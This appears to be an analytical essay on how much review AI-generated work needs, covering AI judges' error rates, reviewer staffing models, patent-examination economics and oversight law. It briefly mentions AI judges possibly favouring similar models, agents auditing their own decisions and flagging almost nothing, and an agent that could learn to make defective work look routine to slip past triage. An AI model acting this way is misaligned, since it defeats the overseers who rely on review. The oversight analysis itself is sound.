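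### Does longer reasoning reduce both kinds of error?

Most other studies vary how much a model reasons or how much work the prompt asks for. Four studies report enough to show whether a reviewer has become better at catching defects or only rejects sound work less often, which accuracy alone doesn't show.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review 228 pieces of chip design code, half of which contained a bug. It tested Claude Haiku 5.5 with and without extended thinking. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether pairs of code changes would produce the same test results, so a wrong "yes" is comparable to a false approval. One prompt let the model choose its method, while the other required it to give evidence for each claim and trace what would happen in each test, which took nearly three times as many steps.

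In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed facts from notes of medical consultations and tested whether an AI judge would notice. They told the judge to list the facts in the conversation and check each one against the note. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models review short programs and asked for either a verdict alone or a verdict with an explanation and a fix.

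| Study | Change in effort | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmud | No extended thinking to extended thinking | 3.5% to 2.6% | 1.8% to 1.8% |
| Ugare and Chandra | 10 steps to 28 steps | 21% to 17% | 22% to 7% |
| Fox and colleagues | No reasoning to high effort | 90% to 68% | 10% to 2% |
| Farrag | Verdict only to explanation and fix | 1.0% to 0.8% | 3.7% to 5.9% |

False approvals fell in all four studies, but in two of them by less than a percentage point. The change for Claude Haiku 5.5 amounts to a single bug. The high-effort figures for medical notes combine three runs by majority vote, so the large improvement there is not due to longer reasoning alone.

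In the comparison of code changes, the longer reviews produced 18 more correct answers out of 170, and 15 of those came from fewer false rejections. The model accepted 62% of pairs in the longer reviews, up from 55% in the shorter ones.

The structure of the second prompt may have mattered more than the extra steps. In another test by Ugare and Chandra, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time in a single call and 87% when it explored the code for about 20 steps without the structured prompt. With that prompt and about 38 steps, it reached 93%.

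Mahmud's experiments also show that extra reasoning can fail to help if it comes after the verdict. Three weaker models, including GPT-4.1, normally gave their verdict before their reasons. Asking for the reasons first raised their accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Telling them to trace the code's logic, but still after the verdict, tripled the length of their answers and lowered accuracy by about a point. Making both changes raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points, mostly by reducing false rejections. Another model, Gemma 4, once declared a piece of code correct and then explained why the code was wrong.

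Several studies find little or no benefit from a higher effort setting alone. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared low and medium effort in ten models that marked answers to difficult exam questions. Neither accuracy nor the balance between the two kinds of error changed noticeably. But the judges were shown the correct answer to each question, so they had little to work out.

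Marking a proof without such a direct comparison should take more reasoning, but the benefit of extra reasoning still depends on the model. In the study of proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with the reference verdicts stayed at 84% with four times as much reasoning. Ten of its 200 decisions changed, but the changes cancelled out. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) also found that reasoning helps most in subjects that require a lot of it, and that larger models benefit less. However, its judges chose the better of two answers, so it did not measure approval rates.

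### Do AI reviewers lean towards acceptance?

The same model can be far too strict on one task and far too lenient on another. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models check each step of AI-written answers to very hard mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. Four of those models also reviewed chip designs in Mahmud's study.

| Model | Chip code: false approvals | Chip code: false rejections | Proof steps: false approvals | Proof steps: false rejections |
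|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 41% | 90% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 59% | 86% | 2% |
| o4-mini | 3% | 16% | 48% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2% | 15% | 38% | 5% |

For each model, Pandit and colleagues published two different averages of the share of correct steps and the share of incorrect steps that it judged correctly. The error rates for proof steps are calculated from these averages. Pandit and colleagues counted every step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong, so a model that missed one mistake could make several false approvals. This strict marking makes the models look somewhat more lenient.

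The contrast may arise because it is easy to find something to object to in code. Mahmud found that models often rejected correct designs because they misapplied the language's rules or invented requirements that the specification didn't contain. In an advanced proof, however, a false step may look normal to a model that can't do the mathematics.

More reasoning mostly prevented mistaken objections to chip code, so approvals rose. On proofs, it should instead lower approvals by helping a model notice faults it would otherwise miss. In the study by Pandit and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b's overall score rose from 61.5 to 74.6 out of 100 with longer reasoning. Weak models in that study failed by accepting nearly everything, so much of the gain probably came from fewer false approvals.

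Other studies have found that AI reviewers lean strongly towards acceptance. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on students' programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that operate a computer. In two thirds of all their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task as complete. An unfinished task, like a missing fact in a medical note, gives the reviewer no faulty passage to point to.

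AI code reviewers also have the opposite reputation, for being too strict, but this comes partly from incorrect labels in the test data. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), by Jin and Chen, found that models rejected much correct code, especially when the prompt asked them to explain and fix it. Farrag repeated the study with newer models, which, with that prompt, rejected 20.3% of the programs originally labeled correct. But the tests for one set of programs had never run their checks, and 79 programs that passed a first audit of the labels still had real defects. After Farrag corrected the labels, the false rejection rate was 5.9%.

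An approval rate can overstate or understate the quality of the work, depending partly on how good the work is. If a reviewer accepts 90% of sound items and 30% of defective ones, its approval rate will be higher than the share of sound items when that share is below 75%, and lower when it is above 75%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both of the reviewer's error rates on a sample that people have checked, then using them to correct the approval rate.

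### Changing the lean without changing the effort

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the prompt's wording affected what share of the judges' errors were false approvals, but the effort setting didn't. The share was 81.3% with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long prompt containing detailed principles and examples. This affected few answers because the judges were so accurate. At their average error rate, a judge would make about 21 errors in 600 answers, of which about 17 would be false approvals with the minimal prompt and 11 with the long one.

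Examples in a prompt can have a much larger effect. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), AI judges marked answers to questions about videos after seeing a few worked examples. Their approval rate was 20 to 30 percentage points above the human consensus rate when most of the examples ended in acceptance, but within about 2 points of it when most ended in rejection. A team that shows its AI reviewer mainly approved work may therefore make it too lenient, even with a large budget.

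A stricter prompt doesn't necessarily make a reviewer better at telling good work from bad. Fox and colleagues asked one judge to check that medical notes were complete as well as accurate. It then flagged 40% of the notes with a missing fact, up from 10%, but it also flagged 32% of the complete notes, up from 9%.

Approval rates also depend on how the results of several passes are combined. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) accepts a proof only if every pass accepts it, so adding passes can lower the approval rate but never raise it. Suppose each pass catches 60% of defective items and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. With three independent passes, the false approval rate would fall from 40% to 6%, but the false rejection rate would rise from 5% to 14%. Both rates would change much less if the passes tended to make the same mistakes.

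Extra passes may barely help under majority voting. Mahmud took five answers from each of three models, and the models' accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points, because all five answers agreed on 93 to 94% of the items. In the study of student feedback, a majority vote of the 14 models caught 19% of the invalid items. Rejecting any item that at least four models voted against raised this to 31%, while the group still accepted 95.5% of the valid items. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) found that examining a proof's details closely was more efficient than repeating a superficial review.

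### When more computation can't help

Reasoning can't replace facts that a reviewer has no access to. When Lijo's reviewer couldn't look things up, it caught none of the planted errors. Claude Opus 4.5 made some of its remaining mistakes because it couldn't read the code of outside software and guessed what the software did from its function names. All 12 of Mahmud's models misjudged one chip design because the specification didn't match the version that the benchmark treated as correct.

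In such cases, it makes more sense to spend money on getting information. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs both the original program and the reviewer's proposed fix. If both pass the tests and behave alike, the filter reverses the rejection. When Farrag reran the filter with the benchmark's own tests, it reversed 62 of 195 false rejections.

When a reviewer already has the information it needs, changing the question can sometimes help more than adding computation. Fox and colleagues measured how often judges scored a complete note above a version with a missing fact, which would happen half the time by guessing. When the judges were asked a general question about accuracy and completeness, high-effort reasoning raised the result from 57% to 67%. Asking whether each fact was present achieved 79% with no extended reasoning at the checking stage. But when a fact was missing from its proper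 place and still appeared elsewhere in the note, the judges remained close to guessing at every level of effort.

Errors that the author and the reviewer share are harder to deal with. Using a different model as the reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different judges often go wrong on the same items. A reviewer related to the author model may be worse. In the study of exam answers, Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed answers from another Gemini model, and nearly all of its errors were false approvals. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that this may be favouritism towards similar models, but they didn't test it with answers from other companies' models.

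One of Ugare and Chandra's examples shows how an author and a reviewer could share a mistake. An AI wrote a change to Django, a web framework, that called a function named "format", apparently assuming it was the one built into Python. With the open-ended prompt, the reviewer made the same assumption and judged the change equivalent to one that worked. With the structured prompt, it searched the project and found that this file used a different function with the same name, which would make the program crash.

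## How many reviewers does a flow of AI work need, and where should their time go?

A team has enough reviewers if their total available time is at least the number of items multiplied by the review time each one needs. The review time an item needs depends on how many defects the team is willing to miss.

Suppose AI agents submit 400 items a day, 30% of them are defective, and each reviewer can review for five hours a day. As in the search model described earlier, a reviewer takes 10 minutes on average to find a defect and never rejects a sound item. To miss only 5% of the defects, a reviewer has to spend 10 × ln 20 ≈ 30 minutes on each item. The team needs 200 hours of review a day, or 40 reviewers, who will still miss about 6 of the 120 defective items.

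| Minutes per item | Reviewers needed | Defective items approved per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 73 |
| 10 | 13 | 44 |
| 20 | 27 | 16 |
| 30 | 40 | 6 |

Each additional defect takes more time to catch as reviews get longer. Extending reviews from 10 minutes to 20 takes about 2.4 hours of extra review time per additional defect caught, and extending them from 20 to 30 takes about 6.5 hours.

A real team might need fewer or more than 40 reviewers. If reviewers stop as soon as they find a defect, about 32 can do the same work. But most of the 114 items they reject will probably come back corrected, and reviewing those for another 30 minutes each would take about 11 more reviewers. A team sized for exactly 400 items a day also has no spare time to clear the backlog from busy days.

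Resubmission also gives a defect more chances to get through. With 10 minutes per item, a reviewer approves 37% of defective items. If an agent submits the same faulty work up to three times and the reviews are independent, the chance that someone approves it is 75%. Limiting resubmissions could therefore improve quality without adding reviewers. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) proposed such a limit on repeat patent applications in *Decreasing the Patent Office's incentives to grant invalid patents*. In Matcham and Schankerman's model, limiting the rounds of negotiation strongly improved screening.

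### When the flow keeps growing

If the load grows by 30% a year, the team in the example will need 52 reviewers after one year and about 149 after five. Naito calculates how little time extra capacity buys in this situation. If capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling it postpones overload by

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years.

A team that started with 80 reviewers instead of 40 would be overloaded after 2.6 years, or after 3.9 years if it hired another 8 every year. Slowing the growth of AI work to 15% a year would help more, because 80 reviewers could then keep up for about five years without further hiring.

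Naito uses the 30% as an illustration rather than a forecast. He assumes that load grows at a compound rate while capacity stays fixed or grows by a constant amount each year. He also assumes that anyone can submit work, that a person or organisation remains accountable for errors, and that no mechanical check can establish whether the work is correct. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals fit these assumptions fairly well. A company that runs its own coding agents fits them less well, because it can slow the agents down and test some of their code automatically.

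Naito proposes capping the load admitted for review. An institution might set aside 100 hours of review a week and carry unfinished work over to the next. It would limit how many items each verified person could submit, and score each item by features that a computer can count, such as pages and references. Anyone who exceeded the limits would have to spend time waiting, in person or online, for each additional submission. Naito presents this waiting requirement only as proof that such a scheme is possible, since it would burden disabled applicants and those in remote areas.

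The cap protects the depth of review but not its speed. If admitted work keeps exceeding 100 hours a week, the backlog grows without limit. In Naito's simulations, which use assumed growth rates, the scheme delays overload from year 5 to year 8 in the median case. It loses its advantage in most runs if submitters learn to evade the scoring within about six years. By year 20, more than 90% of demand exceeds capacity with or without the scheme.

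An organisation can cap the flow more easily when the submitters are its own agents, because they have no right to a hearing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk, and slowing the flow, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds that limit.

AI reviewers might make a cap unnecessary. Overload never occurs if review capacity grows at the same compound rate as the load, according to Naito's own mathematics. He replies that an AI reviewer also needs verification, and that a person who relies on an unverified one is certifying work that nobody has really reviewed.

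This reply is only partly convincing, because people don't have to repeat every AI review. They can check a random sample, and the sample size needed to estimate an error rate is almost the same for 40,000 items as for 4,000, so human work could stay nearly constant while AI review expanded. But checking a sample doesn't prevent mistakes outside it, and people would need a new sample whenever the model or the work changed. Where a single error could be disastrous, Naito's objection still applies.

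AI reviewers can also run out of capacity if their budget is fixed. In the simulation in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026), AI auditors under heavy load reviewed a much smaller share of decisions, but judged those they did review about as well as before. Reviewing the riskiest decisions first recovered some of the lost coverage. Overloaded human reviewers might instead rush through everything, so a manager should track both how many items get reviewed and how well.

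### How long is a check worth?

The right amount of time depends on what a missed defect costs. Lijo works this out for the search model. Let m be the average number of minutes it takes to find a defect and d the defect rate. Let c be the additional minutes of work a defect causes if someone has to deal with it later instead of fixing it at review. The checking time that minimises total work is then

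m × ln(d × c ÷ m).

In the example, 30 minutes of review per item is the best choice if each missed defect causes about 11 extra hours of work. If it causes an hour and a half, 10 minutes is enough. If it causes less than 33 minutes, checking isn't worth the time.

Under this formula, better AI at first reduces the time spent on review but not the number of missed defects. If a missed defect still causes 11 hours of work but the defect rate falls from 30% to 3%, the best checking time falls to 7 minutes and the team needs only 9 reviewers. They miss half of the 12 defective items each day, or about 6, the same number as before. The number of missed defects starts to fall only when the defect rate drops below about 1.5%, at which point checking takes more time than it saves.

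All this requires a good estimate of the defect rate. If the team believes the rate is 3% when it is really 30%, it loses an average of 67 minutes per item once it has dealt with the missed defects. If it believes the rate is 30% when it is really 3%, it loses only 14 minutes per item. A team that is unsure of the rate should therefore check too much rather than too little.

A team also needs evidence before it stops checking. To be 95% confident that the defect rate is below 1.5%, it would need about 200 thorough audits in a row with no defects. Those audits have to cover the same kind of work the team wants to stop checking, because a good record on small bug fixes is weak evidence about new features.

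### The dispute over patent examination

Legal scholars have argued for 25 years over whether more review time is worth its cost. Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, defended quick examination on the grounds that few patents ever matter. He estimated that owners take at most 2% of patents to court, and license or litigate about 5% in total. He argued that it would be cheaper for courts to examine those few closely than for the patent office to examine every application closely.

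Frakes and Wasserman reached the opposite conclusion in 2019. Both sides calculated what would happen if examiners had twice as long.

| | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10% (assumed) | 27% |
| Fall in litigation costs | 10% (assumed) | 44% |
| Applicants' costs | 50% higher per application | $301 million lower in total |
| Annual cost of the change | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
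| Annual saving | $262 million | $904 million |

Applicants' costs matter at least as much here as the number of bad patents. Lemley put total spending on patent litigation and licensing at $2.62 billion a year. Even if all of it fell by 44%, the saving of about $1.15 billion would be less than his estimated cost. He expected better-informed examiners to raise more objections, which applicants would pay attorneys to answer. Frakes and Wasserman expect the opposite, because applications go through 0.56 more rounds with GS-14 examiners than with GS-7 examiners, who have more time.

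Without the $301 million that applicants would save, the benefits fall to $603 million, slightly less than the $660 million cost, so on these figures the case for doubling examiners' time depends on the savings estimate. That estimate is in some tension with Matcham and Schankerman's finding that GS-14 examiners were much less likely than others to negotiate for more than one round, although the two studies may count rounds differently.

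According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent research, an earlier study by Frakes and Wasserman found that patent examiners often issue rushed, poor-quality rejections near deadlines, which lead to more rounds of review and longer delays. A deadline can therefore push a hurried examiner towards rejection in the short run, even though she grants more patents in the end.

Both calculations leave out a good deal. Frakes and Wasserman don't estimate the harm from the higher prices and blocked competition that invalid patents cause, and including it would strengthen their case. But their method also counts avoided lawsuits as a saving even when an examiner wrongly refuses a valid application. Jotwell also asks whether the office could hire enough good examiners, and suggests increasing examiners' time gradually rather than doubling it at once.

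Extra time is easier to justify where mistakes are expensive. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that giving examiners 50% more time for secondary drug patents would cost about $20 million a year, save $44 million in litigation, and bring generic drugs to market earlier, by a total of 18.5 years across all the drugs affected. The litigation figure is uncertain because it relies on an imprecise estimate of how promotions affect lawsuits. But even without those savings, the reform would pay for itself if each year of earlier competition for a drug were worth at least $1.1 million on average.

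### Cheap, late and irreversible errors

Lemley's argument fits AI work whose errors do little harm and are easy to undo. Suppose only 2% of the 400 daily items turn out to matter. Examining those 8 for five hours each would take 40 hours, while giving all 400 items 30 minutes each would take 200. This works only if the team can identify the 8 before they do much harm. The team probably can for an internal draft or a change to a web page's layout, because someone will look closely at the draft before using it and users will complain about the layout.

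It is harder to judge how much review is needed for errors that surface late. Frakes and Wasserman discount $572 million of future litigation savings to $491 million because the lawsuits come years after the patents. But delay can also make an error more harmful. A wrong assumption in a database may take an hour to correct on the first day and weeks to correct after a year, when other programs depend on it. Similarly, patients pay higher prices for a drug with an invalid patent until a court strikes the patent down. If harm accumulates in this way, a thorough early review is worth more.

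Later review cannot fix irreversible errors, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a file or publishing private data. The organisation has to check such actions beforehand, or make them reversible by keeping backups and delaying their effect. Making them reversible may well be cheaper than adding reviewers.

### Giving risky items more time

A team can catch more defects in the same total time if it knows which items are more likely to have them. Suppose half of the 400 items have a defect rate of 50% and the other half 10%. The average is still 30%, so 13 reviewers who spend 10 minutes on every item miss 44 defective items a day. If they spend 18 minutes on each risky item and 2 on each of the others, they miss 33. To miss that few while spending equal time on every item, the team would need about four more reviewers.

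This depends on sorting the items correctly. If the two groups have the same defect rate, the uneven split raises the number of missed defects from 44 to 59. Even with correct sorting, reviewers approve about 82% of the defective items in the low-risk group. An agent that learned to make its work look routine could exploit this, so a team should fully review a few randomly chosen low-risk items.

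Likelihood of error isn't the only thing to consider. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, score each item as

risk × ease of repair × impact ÷ cost of review.

One test used 720 AI answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking the answers by risk alone or by the full score filled almost the whole review queue with wrong answers. But the full score selected about 102 errors that a reviewer could correct from the available evidence, compared with 43 for risk alone.

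The test was artificial, since the researchers planted the errors and used fixed rules to decide which ones were repairable. The full score also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because many were hard to repair. That would be a problem for a reviewer who can refuse commands. She can stop a dangerous command without knowing how to fix it, so ease of repair should count for little when she decides which commands to check.

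### Making each item quicker to check

Reviewers can also catch more defects if the defects are easier to find. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that "Verification must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance." It recommends showing reviewers the evidence behind each output, and describes a website where the agent can only propose changes in a fixed format and can't publish a page itself. If such measures halved the average time to find a defect, the team in the example could limit missed defects to 5% with 20 reviewers instead of 40.

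Smaller items may help for the same reason, though splitting work in two doesn't always halve the effort. Splitting saves the most when a reviewer has to compare many parts with one another. Naito points out that a patent examiner compares each claim with each earlier document. Twenty claims and twenty documents make 400 comparisons, whereas two applications with ten of each make 200 in total. Splitting a program this way could hide a defect that appears only when the two halves run together, so someone still has to check the whole.

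Size limits also encourage evasion. Naito reports that after the European Patent Office introduced extra fees for long lists of claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. A coding agent with a line limit could similarly write denser code that takes longer to read.

Requiring reviewers to give reasons for approval would remove one advantage that approval has over rejection. A short statement of what the reviewer checked might discourage her from approving work she hasn't read. But if writing it takes 3 of her 10 minutes and doesn't help her notice anything, the search model predicts 60 missed defects a day instead of 44. The statement would also lose most of its value if reviewers had an AI model write it. The requirement therefore makes most sense for a few high-risk items.

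Using an AI reviewer first could save more time. Suppose it rejects 60% of the defective items and no sound ones. People then have 328 items to check, of which 48 are defective. Eleven reviewers with 10 minutes per item would miss about 18 of the defective items, while 13 reviewers without the AI would miss 44. If the AI catches mostly the easy defects and the rest take twice as long to find, the 11 reviewers would miss 29.

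Even 29 may be optimistic, because people tend to miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare, and they may trust work that has already passed a check. The AI reviewer should also be separate from the agent that did the work. In the simulation in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, agents that audited their own decisions flagged well under 1% of them, while a separate auditor flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy it enforced.

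### Audits that affect the reviewer

Reviewers seem to be more careful when someone checks their decisions and the result matters to them. Patent Progress' *Further Evidence That Examiners Can Be Incentivized To Improve Patent Quality* (2018) reports that the allowance rate of patent examiners seeking signatory authority fell from about 32.5% to 27.5% per action while they were under review, and rose again afterwards.

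These figures come from a study in the *AIPLA Quarterly Journal* by two former examiners, Eric Blatt and Lian Huang, who used patent office records from 2001 to 2012. *USPTO Incentive Policies Influence Patentability Decisions* (Blatt and Huang, 2018) summarises the results. An examiner's review lasts almost two years, and supervisors check a substantial share of her decisions. If she makes too many errors, she doesn't get the authority or the promotion and pay rise that come with it.

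The fall of 5 percentage points is in the share of decision letters that grant an application, not the share of applications granted. Suppose an examiner writes two letters on each of 100 applications and grants 65. Her allowance rate per action is 65 out of 200, or 32.5%. If she grants the same 65 applications but writes 236 letters, the rate falls to 27.5%. The examiners under review may have refused more applications, or they may have only asked for more changes before granting them.

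Some evidence suggests that examiners under review became more careful, not merely stricter. Blatt writes on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, that they withdrew and corrected their own rejections about 50% more often. The credit system normally discourages this, because an examiner earns no credit for replacing a mistaken final rejection with a new one but earns half a credit for granting the patent. Blatt and Huang also found that strong quality incentives may lead to fewer appeals.

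Examiners got no extra official hours when they entered the review, so the study suggests reviewers can improve without a larger time budget. The examiners may have worked unpaid overtime, though, which people could manage for two years with a promotion in sight but perhaps not for a whole career. The published summaries also mention no independent check, such as a European decision, on whether the examiners' decisions were correct.

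Ordinary annual audits seem to have had no such effect. Supervisors checked at least four of each examiner's decisions a year, but calculated her error rate by dividing the errors they found by all the decisions she had made. According to Patent Progress, an examiner who made 73 decisions and had errors in all four that were checked had an error rate of 5.5%, which earned a "commendable" rating.

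A team would also learn little about individual reviewers from random audits of AI work. In the example with 40 reviewers, each one misses a defect about once every seven working days. An auditor who rechecks 5% of approvals and never makes a mistake would find one of a given reviewer's misses about every 133 working days, which is far too seldom to base a promotion on.

Planted defects provide information much faster, because each one is a test. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding known bad outputs and replays of near misses to the normal flow of work. To estimate a false approval rate of around 40% to within 10 percentage points, a team would need roughly 90 planted defects. At 5 a day and 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take half of one reviewer's time for about four weeks. This measures the team as a whole, and comparing individuals fairly would take much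 longer.

A sensible arrangement would use planted defects to measure how much reviewers catch, and random audits to find kinds of defect nobody thought to plant. The audits should include rejected items, because reviewers who are penalized only for bad approvals can protect themselves by rejecting everything doubtful.

### Senior reviewers and new ones

The patent office expects a GS-14 examiner to work about 1.9 times as fast as one at GS-7. In the search model, this leaves the false approval rate unchanged only if the GS-14 examiner also finds defects 1.9 times as fast. The promotion studies suggest that examiners learn, but not enough to make up for the lost hours straight away. The Hamilton Project (2023), the policy group that published Frakes and Wasserman's proposals, says they include more time for examiners, "particularly for those at higher pay grades".

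Senior reviewers of AI work should probably get somewhat less time per item than beginners, but the cut should be smaller than their gain in speed. By Lijo's formula, if a typical reviewer in the example should spend 30 minutes on an item, one who finds defects twice as fast should spend about 18 minutes rather than half the time, because she finds more in each extra minute. A team should measure her speed with planted defects rather than infer it from her years of service, since experience with an older model's mistakes may not help her find a new model's.

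Giving senior reviewers the riskiest items and enough time to deal with them may be better still. This would make their approval rates hard to compare with those of junior colleagues, who would see better work. Assigning a small share of items at random would still allow a fair comparison.

New reviewers also need protection from the quota, because their first months may be the easiest time to influence their standards. Patent examiners kept some of the strictness or leniency that prevailed when they joined. A team could give a new reviewer a light load at first, have a colleague review the same items independently, and discuss the cases where they disagree. She should learn about both the defects she missed and the sound work she rejected, because the aim is accuracy and the patent cohorts differed only in how readily they granted patents. A manager who praises her mainly for clearing the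 queue will probably teach her to approve quickly.

### What the law requires

Current rules on human oversight generally don't set a minimum review time. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have human overseers who can monitor them and detect and deal with anomalies. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organisations, in its AI risk framework, to define and document how they oversee AI. Naito observes that such rules describe what reviewers must do but not how their capacity should keep pace with the volume of work.

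Article 14 arguably implies some minimum review time, because a person with 10 seconds per decision may not really be able to detect anomalies. But its wording gives no obvious way to choose between 10 minutes and 30 in the staffing example, where reviewers miss 44 defects a day at 10 minutes and 6 at 30. To check whether oversight is real, a regulator could ask for the number of items per reviewer, the time spent on each, and the share of planted defects that the reviewers caught.
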